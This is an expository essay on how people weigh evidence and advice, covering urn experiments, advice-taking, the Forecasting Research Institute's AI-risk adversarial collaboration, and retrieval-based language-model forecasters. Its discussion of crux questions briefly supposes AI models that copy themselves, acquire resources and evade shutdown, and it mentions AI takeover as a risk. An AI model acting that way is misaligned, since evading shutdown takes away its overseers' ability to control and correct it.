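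Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, found that people tend to give too little weight to both base rates and new evidence. Underreaction to evidence was "by far the dominant direction of bias", and it was worse when the evidence was stronger. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier work similarly but adds that the weights vary between people and situations. Most later research has tried to explain that variation, since a general tendency to underreact can't account for cases where people overreact.

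### Sample size and the source of the signals

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence looks, and weight is how much of it there is or how reliable it is. A glowing reference from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight.

In one of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people were told that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both contain five more heads than tails, so both have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and justify 88% confidence that the coin favours heads. But people were much more confident after the short, unbroken run. Griffin and Tversky concluded that people start from how striking the evidence is and adjust too little for the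 size of the sample. That makes them overconfident when a small sample is lopsided and underconfident when a large sample shows a modest majority.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how people respond to the process that produces the evidence. Participants watched a series of red and blue balls and judged whether the source had switched from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one. Massey and Wu varied how often the source switched and how much the two urns differed.

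These settings greatly affect how much a blue ball should change the estimate. Suppose the chance of a switch before the first draw is 2%, and one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue. Drawing a blue ball raises the probability of a switch only from 2% to 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, a blue ball raises it from 20% to 69%. Someone who answered 30% both times would give ten times the correct figure in the stable system and less than half of it in the unstable one.

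Massey and Wu found a milder form of this mistake, which they called system neglect. People paid attention mainly to the balls they saw and too little to the system that produced them. They overreacted most when switches were rare and the balls were weak evidence, and underreacted most when switches were common and the balls were strong evidence.

### Weak and strong signals

Most of the evidence for underreaction comes from fairly strong signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out that Benjamin's review covers 21 papers on two-urn tasks of this kind, but none of those that showed people a single ball used urns with a split closer to even than 60/40. They suspected that people would overreact to signals that were weak enough.

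They start with a person who knows which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. For example, a good poll clearly improves a candidate's chances, but it's hard to tell by how much. A person with only a rough estimate of the strength will sensibly adjust it towards the strength of a typical piece of news. As a result, they overestimate the strength of weak news and underestimate the strength of strong news.

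In the first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card drawn from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. They then stated how likely it was that the card came from each deck. The decks had irregular sizes, 337 or 1,665 cards, to make the calculation hard. The more common suit made up between 50.5% and 95% of a deck. Accurate answers raised the chance of winning $100.

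Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The answers fit a simple formula, in which S is the size of the log likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76.

The formula is correct only at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, where one suit makes up 64% of the deck. The table below applies the formula to the rate-cut forecast, starting from 30%.

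| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Correct forecast | Forecast according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 40% |
| 3 | 56% | 52% |
| 10 | 81% | 69% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% |

Overreacting to a single weak signal hardly matters, whereas underreacting to a strong one makes the forecast wrong by more than ten points. But small errors can accumulate. If 20 independent items each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and all favour a cut, the correct forecast is 74%. A forecaster who exaggerated each item as the formula implies, and added them up, would reach 89%. This may partly explain why Slovic's handicappers became so much more confident as they received variables that they themselves considered less important.

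But people may not add up evidence so mechanically. Augenblick and colleagues also confirmed Griffin and Tversky's finding that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength. The reduction was about the same at every strength, so it looks like a separate bias, which would offset some of the overreaction when a forecaster considers many weak items together. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, so bias may affect what forecasters choose to read as well as how they interpret it.

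A follow-up experiment with another 500 people varied the prior between 25%, 33% and 50%. The pattern was the same, and people gave the prior nearly its full weight (about 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the method). In both experiments, the bias was larger in people whose answers were more erratic, and it shrank with practice. Both results fit the idea that the bias comes from imprecise estimates of strength.

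Card decks are unlike news, so the researchers also tested 500 basketball fans. The fans read about situations in an imaginary professional game, such as a one-point lead with about two and a half minutes left in a quarter, and were told the team's chance of winning, as calculated from past games. Then they saw whether the next shot went in and gave a new probability. The fans knew that a basket late in the game is much stronger evidence than one near the start, but they didn't adjust for this enough. They gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight and shots in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of the correct weight.

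Markets show a similar pattern. The correct likelihood ratios are unknown there, so Augenblick and colleagues used the rule that belief movement should, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty. They applied it to about 260,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and to roughly 20 years of S&P 500 option prices. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and a day's news could reveal little about it. Within two weeks of an option's expiry, they moved by the right amount or too little.

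### Complexity and the question asked

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, offer a broader theory based on two mental limits with opposite effects. People cannot attend to every possibility, so they focus on those the evidence brings to mind and neglect the rest, which leads them to overreact. They then process the evidence imprecisely, which leads them to underreact. With only two urns there is little to neglect, so imprecision matters more and people underreact. When there are many possible states of the world, selective attention matters more and people overreact. Ba and colleagues also predict overreaction to noisy or surprising signals and underreaction to precise or confirming ones, and their own preregistered experiments support these predictions. Their theory would explain why people typically underreact in simple laboratory tasks but more often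 overreact in financial markets.

This theory and the one from Augenblick and colleagues make largely the same predictions about weak and strong signals. Their predictions differ when an experimenter adds more possible urns but keeps the strength of a signal fixed. Ba and colleagues expect people to react more, whereas a theory based on signal strength alone gives no reason to expect a change, unless the harder problem makes people's estimates less precise. If the urns and the strength of each ball stay the same but switches between urns become more common, system neglect predicts that people will underreact more, because they fail to allow for the higher chance of a switch.

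How far people move also depends on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information and asked them either to infer an underlying state or to forecast a future outcome. People underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they made the forecast. In the urn example, one red ball means a 70% chance that the urn is the mostly red one, but only a 58% chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) that the next ball will be red. A forecaster who expects red again simply because it just came up can easily put that chance above 58%, even if they would have put the chance of the mostly red urn below 70%. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different rules of thumb for the two tasks.

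This result is hard to explain with any theory that depends only on the strength of the signal, since the signal was the same for both questions. It also limits how much we can learn about forecasting from the urn experiments. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that underreaction is more common in experiments on inference, while overreaction is more common in surveys of economic and financial forecasts, particularly over long horizons.

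The later paper *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) tries to bring the findings together. A signal's strength depends on several features, such as how different the urns are and how many balls the experimenter draws. In the paper's theory, people start with an expectation based on experience and adjust it only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they pay to that feature. Someone who is insensitive to one feature will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but someone who is insensitive to several can overreact to both. The theory can fit more of the evidence than its rivals, but a researcher would have to know which features a person notices before using it to predict their reaction to a particular news story.

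### Being unsure of one's own answer

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) argue that people are insensitive to evidence because they doubt their own reasoning. A person may know exactly what the evidence is and still be unsure what to conclude from it. To measure this doubt, Enke and Graeber asked people how certain they were that their answer was close to the best possible one. Those who were less certain gave answers closer to a default, such as 50% when the question has two possible outcomes.

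Enke and Graeber's theory implies that doubt makes people underreact in general. Augenblick and colleagues instead expect doubtful people to react as if the signal had average strength, and so to overreact when it is weak. When they asked their own participants a version of Enke and Graeber's question, those who reported more doubt seemed less sensitive to signal strength, but the statistical evidence was weak. Which theory applies may depend on whether people can tell which way the evidence points. People who can't tell have no reason to move in either direction, so they cautiously keep their original judgment.

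*Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty* (Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich, 2026) reports an experiment testing whether a forecast has less influence when it is harder to read. In June 2020, 1,036 US residents predicted inflation over the next 12 months. Each person then saw a real prediction by one professional forecaster, between 0.35% and 2.90%, along with how often that forecaster had missed by more than one percentage point in the past ten years. After that, they could revise their own prediction.

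The researchers presented each professional forecast in one of four formats:

- a single figure for the year
- four quarterly figures, which people had to combine
- a graph with awkwardly spaced labels, from which people had to read off the value
- a graph of the four quarterly figures

People moved about 86% of the way from their own prediction to the professional's with the single figure, 77% with quarterly figures, 62% with the simple graph, and 47% with the quarterly graph. The information was essentially the same each time, so the extra effort of interpreting it nearly halved its influence.

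The smaller moves were not necessarily worse. In the model that Beckmann and colleagues use, the right weight on the professional's forecast is

variance of own error / (variance of own error + variance of professional's error).

Difficulty in processing the forecast adds a third variance to the denominator, which reduces the weight on the forecast. On average, people expected to miss by more than one point in 4.9 of ten predictions, whereas the professionals had missed by that much in about 3.3. If errors are independent and normally distributed, those figures imply a weight of about two-thirds. By that standard, people who saw the single figure moved too far, and those who saw the quarterly graph did not move far enough. But the participants' first predictions varied so widely that many participants must have been less accurate than they thought, which would justify a larger move.

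The experiment also only partly supports the cognitive uncertainty explanation. If complex formats made people less sure what to conclude, their reported uncertainty about inflation should have risen, but it did not. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been too small to show up on their ten-point scale. People who found the graph tedious may also have paid less attention to it. Inattention would help explain why 328 of the 1,036 participants did not revise their predictions at all. Some of them may instead have distrusted the professionals, since people often discount advice.

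These results need not contradict the theory that complexity causes overreaction. Ba and colleagues predict overreaction when a problem has more possibilities than a person can keep in mind. A hard-to-read graph is complex in a different sense, because it makes the evidence harder to process, and they also expect imprecise processing to make people react too little.

Too much certainty can also keep people from changing their forecasts. In a preregistered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) manipulated overprecision, the tendency to overestimate how accurate one's beliefs are. Overprecision reduced updating, and so did making information more costly. Forecasters who don't update may therefore doubt their reading of the news, or they may think they don't need the news.

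### Whether a signal seems useful

People also have to decide whether a piece of information is relevant. *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment* (Andries, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studied this decision with a simulated stock index. In each round, participants saw a graph of the index's past returns and of a second series called Variable A. They knew that Variable A helped predict returns in only some rounds, but not which ones. They said whether they thought Variable A was useful, forecast the next return, and divided money between the index and cash.

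The last return did not help predict the next one in any round, and participants knew that the average return was 6.07%. Participants who thought Variable A was useless should therefore have forecast 6.07% every time. Instead, they based their forecasts on the last return, expecting high returns to follow high ones. When the same people thought Variable A was useful, they stopped extrapolating from the last return and relied on Variable A alone. Their forecasts then varied with it roughly as a rational forecaster's would with limited information.

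So the same person could overreact to noise in one round and respond sensibly to a signal in the next, depending on whether they had found something that seemed worth using. This suggests that some overreaction happens because people want a basis for their forecast and use whatever is available. But the experiment did not randomly assign people to believe the signal was useful, and the rounds where the connection was easy to see may also have been the ones where it was easy to use.

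Andries and colleagues found that people changed their investments much less than their own forecasts justified, especially when those forecasts were extrapolations. They show that a researcher who saw only the investments would wrongly conclude that people always underreact to information and hardly extrapolate. People can revise a belief without acting on it, so researchers who study updating have to ask for forecasts directly.

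### How irrelevant detail weakens relevant evidence

Irrelevant information can reduce the influence of relevant information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), in *The Dilution Effect*, asked participants to make predictions about people from short descriptions. Some descriptions contained only relevant facts, while others added irrelevant details to the same facts. The irrelevant details made the predictions less extreme, much as weakening the relevant evidence would have. For instance, if learning that a student works very long hours raises someone's prediction of the student's grades, learning the student's hair colour should not lower it.

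Nisbett and colleagues explained this by saying that people judge by similarity. A person who works long hours resembles the image of a top student, and each unrelated detail weakens the resemblance. Alternatively, people may assume that an experimenter mentions a fact for a reason, and so look for meaning in it. People can recognise worthless evidence when it is obvious and arrives alone. When Augenblick and colleagues drew a card from one of two identical decks, 96% of the answers stayed at exactly 50%.

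Dilution would also occur if people averaged the implications of several facts when they should add them. If a forecaster reads the report about the rate cut alongside two irrelevant facts and averages the three log likelihood ratios, the forecast rises only to 38% instead of 56%. Averaging can also make a longer briefing move a forecast less than a shorter one, even if everything in it points in the same direction. For example, a second item with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should take the forecast from 56% to 59%, but a forecaster who averages the two items ends up at 44%.

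## Why do other people's forecasts and arguments change so few minds?

Someone else's forecast can sum up in a single number facts and reasoning that the listener lacks, yet people usually move less than halfway towards it. Hearing the reasons behind the number may not do much to change their minds either. When two groups who disagreed about the dangers of AI spent eight weeks discussing them, most of the gap between their forecasts remained.

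### Weight on advice

Psychologists measure the influence of advice with a simple task. A person estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise. The weight on advice is how far the person moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

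Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a rate cut at 30%, hears that a colleague puts it at 70%, and moves to 42%. The forecaster has moved 12 of the 40 points between the two forecasts, so the weight given to the colleague's forecast is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the colleague, and a weight of 1 means adopting the colleague's number.

Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that people moved roughly 20% to 30% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, or 39% of the way. The true average may be lower, because studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the published record. Responses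 also vary a lot around the average, since people often keep their own estimate unchanged and only sometimes combine it with the advice.

The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5 on the adviser's estimate, which is right when both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The weight should be higher if the adviser is more accurate.

A forecaster who fully adopts an adviser's probability may still have moved too little. In the earlier example of two calibrated experts at 70% and 80%, the expert at 70% should move to 90% if their evidence is independent, which means giving the other expert a weight of about 2. If their evidence overlaps almost completely, the expert at 70% should move to 76%, a weight of about 0.6.

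In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, people's beliefs about the adviser had the clearest effect on how far they moved towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser seemed likely to give poor advice (a novice, for example), 37% when the adviser was described neutrally, and 48% when the adviser seemed likely to give good advice (an expert, for example). Age, gender and national culture had no measurable effect. The researchers could classify how accurate the advice actually was for only about a third of the results, so they could not establish how well people recognise good advice without a label.

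People may discount forecasts less than other kinds of advice. When they knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts, but only 35% on questions with a definite answer.

### Why people discount advice

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Some researchers dispute this, but it fits the finding that people take more advice when they know little about a question or find it hard. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, so they treat an average adviser almost like a bad one. The small difference between 32% and 37% is consistent with that. People may also value their independence or want to keep a good opinion of their own judgment.

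People may discount advice out of a habit that is sensible in everyday life but poorly suited to the laboratory, where advisers usually have nothing to gain by misleading them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that they also have to live in a world where trusting too readily can do them serious harm.

In experiments with several advisers, people gave weight to the opinions nearest their own and ignored the distant ones. Dropping outliers can improve an average, but these people treated an opinion as an outlier when it was far from their own, which can lead to mistakes.

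### Neglecting a good statistical forecast

People also underuse advice from a statistical model. Lim and O'Connor (1995), in *Judgemental Adjustment of Initial Forecasts*, asked people to forecast a series of numbers, showed them a statistical forecast and let them revise. The statistical forecast was more reliable than their own, but they stayed too close to their first answers, even after many rounds of practice.

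Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental Forecasts of Time Series Affected by Special Events*, used simulated sales figures that jumped during occasional promotions. The statistical forecast took no account of the promotions. A sensible forecaster would leave it alone in ordinary periods and add an allowance for the promotion in the others. Instead, people tended to alter the forecast when it was reliable and ignore it during promotions, when it would have been a good starting point. They failed to see what the forecast already accounted for, so a general distrust of models does not fully explain their errors.

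### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, exchanging arguments should help. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions). They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

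AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Some readers blamed the tournament's format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and could not absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant wrote that discussion within the teams had faded as the tournament went on.

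### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed a second study partly to answer these criticisms. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

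Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also received recommended reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts.

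| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Percentage points understate changes near zero, but the moves were also small in log-odds: the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way to the sceptics' starting point, and the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way to the concerned group's. Both shifts were much smaller than the 39% typical of advice experiments, although a group's median is only a rough guide to how far its members moved.

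Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 that March. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it cannot show how much the arguments contributed.

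Simple misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human and distrusted a case built mostly on theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought AI was advancing quickly and nobody knew how to align it, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. But people can list an argument without fully grasping it, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

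### Looking for questions that would change minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions about the near future whose answers would change forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the forecast if the event did not happen, because a coherent person's current forecast is the average of their forecasts for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

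Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. The crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy, the measure of uncertainty that corresponds to log loss. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

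- entropy now, at 25%: 0.562
- expected entropy after the answer: 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533
- value of information: 0.562 − 0.533 = 0.029

An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. The best question for a concerned participant was typically worth about that much. For the typical sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% as much as an oracle, but sceptics had far less uncertainty to remove.

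Many questions would not have changed participants' forecasts, whatever the answer. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data page, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks would become much more serious by 2030. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not that happened. The median participant in each group also would not have changed their forecast after learning whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030.

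A question can be informative without bringing people together, so the researchers also calculated how much each answer should narrow the gap. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

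| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake's forecast would barely change either way, so finding the abilities would widen the gap and not finding them would narrow it. The researchers combined the two people's probabilities into a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than now. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use.

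Even this small reduction depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the event is. By Yael's probabilities, Yael's forecast should end up at 22.9% on average, so Yael has no reason to expect the gap to shrink. Blake expects it to shrink because he thinks the abilities are less likely to appear. If two coherent forecasters agree on the chance of an event, they cannot expect its outcome to reduce the gap between their probabilities. A strong crux therefore needs two people who disagree about what will happen by 2030 but agree about what it would mean.

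Such questions were hard to find, partly because participants often disagreed about what a given outcome would mean. For example, they considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

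For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that people respond to an adviser's apparent quality, but here the two groups disagreed about which advisers were good.

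Participants may also have misjudged what would change their minds. The concerned group often expected particular AI policies to make little difference, yet the political response was the most common reason they gave for revising their forecasts. Their median forecast of catastrophe after two incidents in which AI killed people, the second deadlier than the first, was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question but 17% when they spent about an hour.

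### How the early questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

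Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts made the larger errors there. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' larger errors on climate technology left the two groups about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. A participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

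Most participants would have been more accurate on these questions if they had given other people's forecasts more weight. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

More recently, the institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that this happens by 2100. On this question, at least, the superforecasters did not expect slower progress than the experts. The tournament's early results gave dates for a different milestone, so the new dates do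 not show how far either group has moved since 2022 or whether its view of the risk has changed.

### Should they have moved further?

Much of what the 22 participants heard in 2023 was probably familiar to them. The sceptics had already discussed AI risk in the tournament, and many of the concerned participants worked on it. An argument someone has already weighed has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however well an opponent puts it. Rosenberg and colleagues note that discussion by itself gave participants little new evidence about what AI would do.

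Scholars who run new studies to test their disagreements seem to change their minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. These are participants' own accounts, and a reported change may be very small.

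The AI groups also disagreed about how to reason about unprecedented events. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, because many animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. These starting points affect how much weight a person gives to almost every later argument, so two people can update consistently on the same debate and still end up far apart.

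Part of the gap came from the question the groups were asked. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics mostly expected trouble later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that the focus on extinction could mislead, because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

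These reasons are better grounds for resisting the other group's arguments than for disregarding its forecasts. After eight weeks of sharing what they knew, the groups still gave probabilities of 0.12% and 20% for the same event, so at least one of those estimates was probably far from what the evidence warranted. The superforecasters could point to their records on short-term questions and the researchers to their knowledge of AI, but nobody has shown that either predicts accuracy many decades ahead.

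It is less clear what a fair compromise would be. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. Even the lower figure would have required the median sceptic to raise their forecast about fourteenfold, and it would have required the median concerned participant to cut theirs by more than 90%.

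## Does giving language models more information improve their forecasts?

Recent AI forecasters usually do better, sometimes much better, when they can search the news. But in several experiments, adding text had no clear benefit, and in a few it made forecasts worse. The effect seems to depend on how relevant the text is, how the system selects it, what the question is about and how capable the model is.

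### How an AI forecaster works

A language model's training text stops at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, so by itself the model contains no information about later events. OpenAI gives 31 May 2024 as the cutoff for o3, which researchers used to forecast events in 2025. AI forecasters fill the gap with retrieval, which means searching for documents and adding them to the model's prompt before it forecasts.

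Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, describe a typical system, which follows a 2024 design by Halawi and colleagues:

1. The system receives a question, some background and the rules for deciding the answer.
2. A language model writes several search queries.
3. A search engine returns articles. In tests on past events, it has to leave out anything published after the date of the forecast.
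4. The model rates how relevant each article is, and the system keeps the best ones.
5. The model condenses those articles into a summary.
6. The model reasons about the question and states a probability. It does this several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
7. The system combines the probabilities, often by taking the median.

A useful fact never reaches the sixth step if the queries miss it or the summary leaves it out.

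Metaculus runs dozens of simple forecasting bots to compare language models. Each bot searches the internet, makes five forecasts using a prompt of about 30 lines, and submits a combination of them. The prompt tells the model to write how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could be no or yes. It also says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which may itself limit how far news moves the forecast.

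*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model research the question separately, each choosing its next search after reading the results of the last. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten forecasts. Finally, because language models tend to hedge towards 50%, the system multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%.

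### How good the best systems are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

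Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters by calculating

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

for the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the following season, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still human.

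Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes in *Not So Fast* that AI systems have caught up with human forecasters. It says that some of ForecastBench's platform questions can be answered with just a sports database or climate records, and that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly reuse market prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that specialised systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

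de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is research. De Neufville, a skilled human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. But the models have also improved in other ways, so their better scores don't show how much the research contributes. That requires giving the same model the same questions with and without the extra information.

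### Added facts with no clear benefit

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, compared forecasts that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made with different amounts of information. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The extra information came from forecasters' comments on the platform. Gemini condensed the comments on each question into three separate units of facts, statistics or general background. A model received none of them, one (partial information) or all three (full information).

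The models worked in groups of three, either one of each kind or three copies of the same model. In the mixed groups, average log loss was 0.567 without extra information. Partial information changed it by −0.025 (standard error 0.035) and full information by −0.038 (standard error 0.039). In the single-model groups, average log loss was 0.548 without extra information. Partial information changed it by +0.001 and full information by −0.008 (standard error 0.039 for both). None of these changes was statistically significant.

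Schneider and Schramm conclude that the information did not improve accuracy, but their figures do not rule out a sizeable gain. In the mixed groups, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of full information on log loss runs from −0.114 to +0.038, or from a 20% reduction to a 7% increase. The method of analysis may account for some of this uncertainty. The average without information had a standard error of 0.027, and comparing two unrelated sets of questions with that much variation would give a standard error of 0.027 × √2, or about 0.038. The reported standard error of the effect is close to that, even though the questions were the same each time. Comparing the forecasts question by question could have been more precise.

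The experiment also measured accuracy rather than how much the forecasts changed, so the models may have ignored the added facts or revised their forecasts in ways that did not help on average. Schneider and Schramm read some of the models' explanations and found that those written with more information looked better and often cited facts that seemed relevant. They suggest that condensing the comments may have removed important nuance or made the models overconfident. *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026) offers some support for the suggestion about lost nuance. In its tests on numerical series, news improved the forecasts, but they were worse when a model compressed the news without guidance than when the news was compressed by a method trained to keep what was useful.

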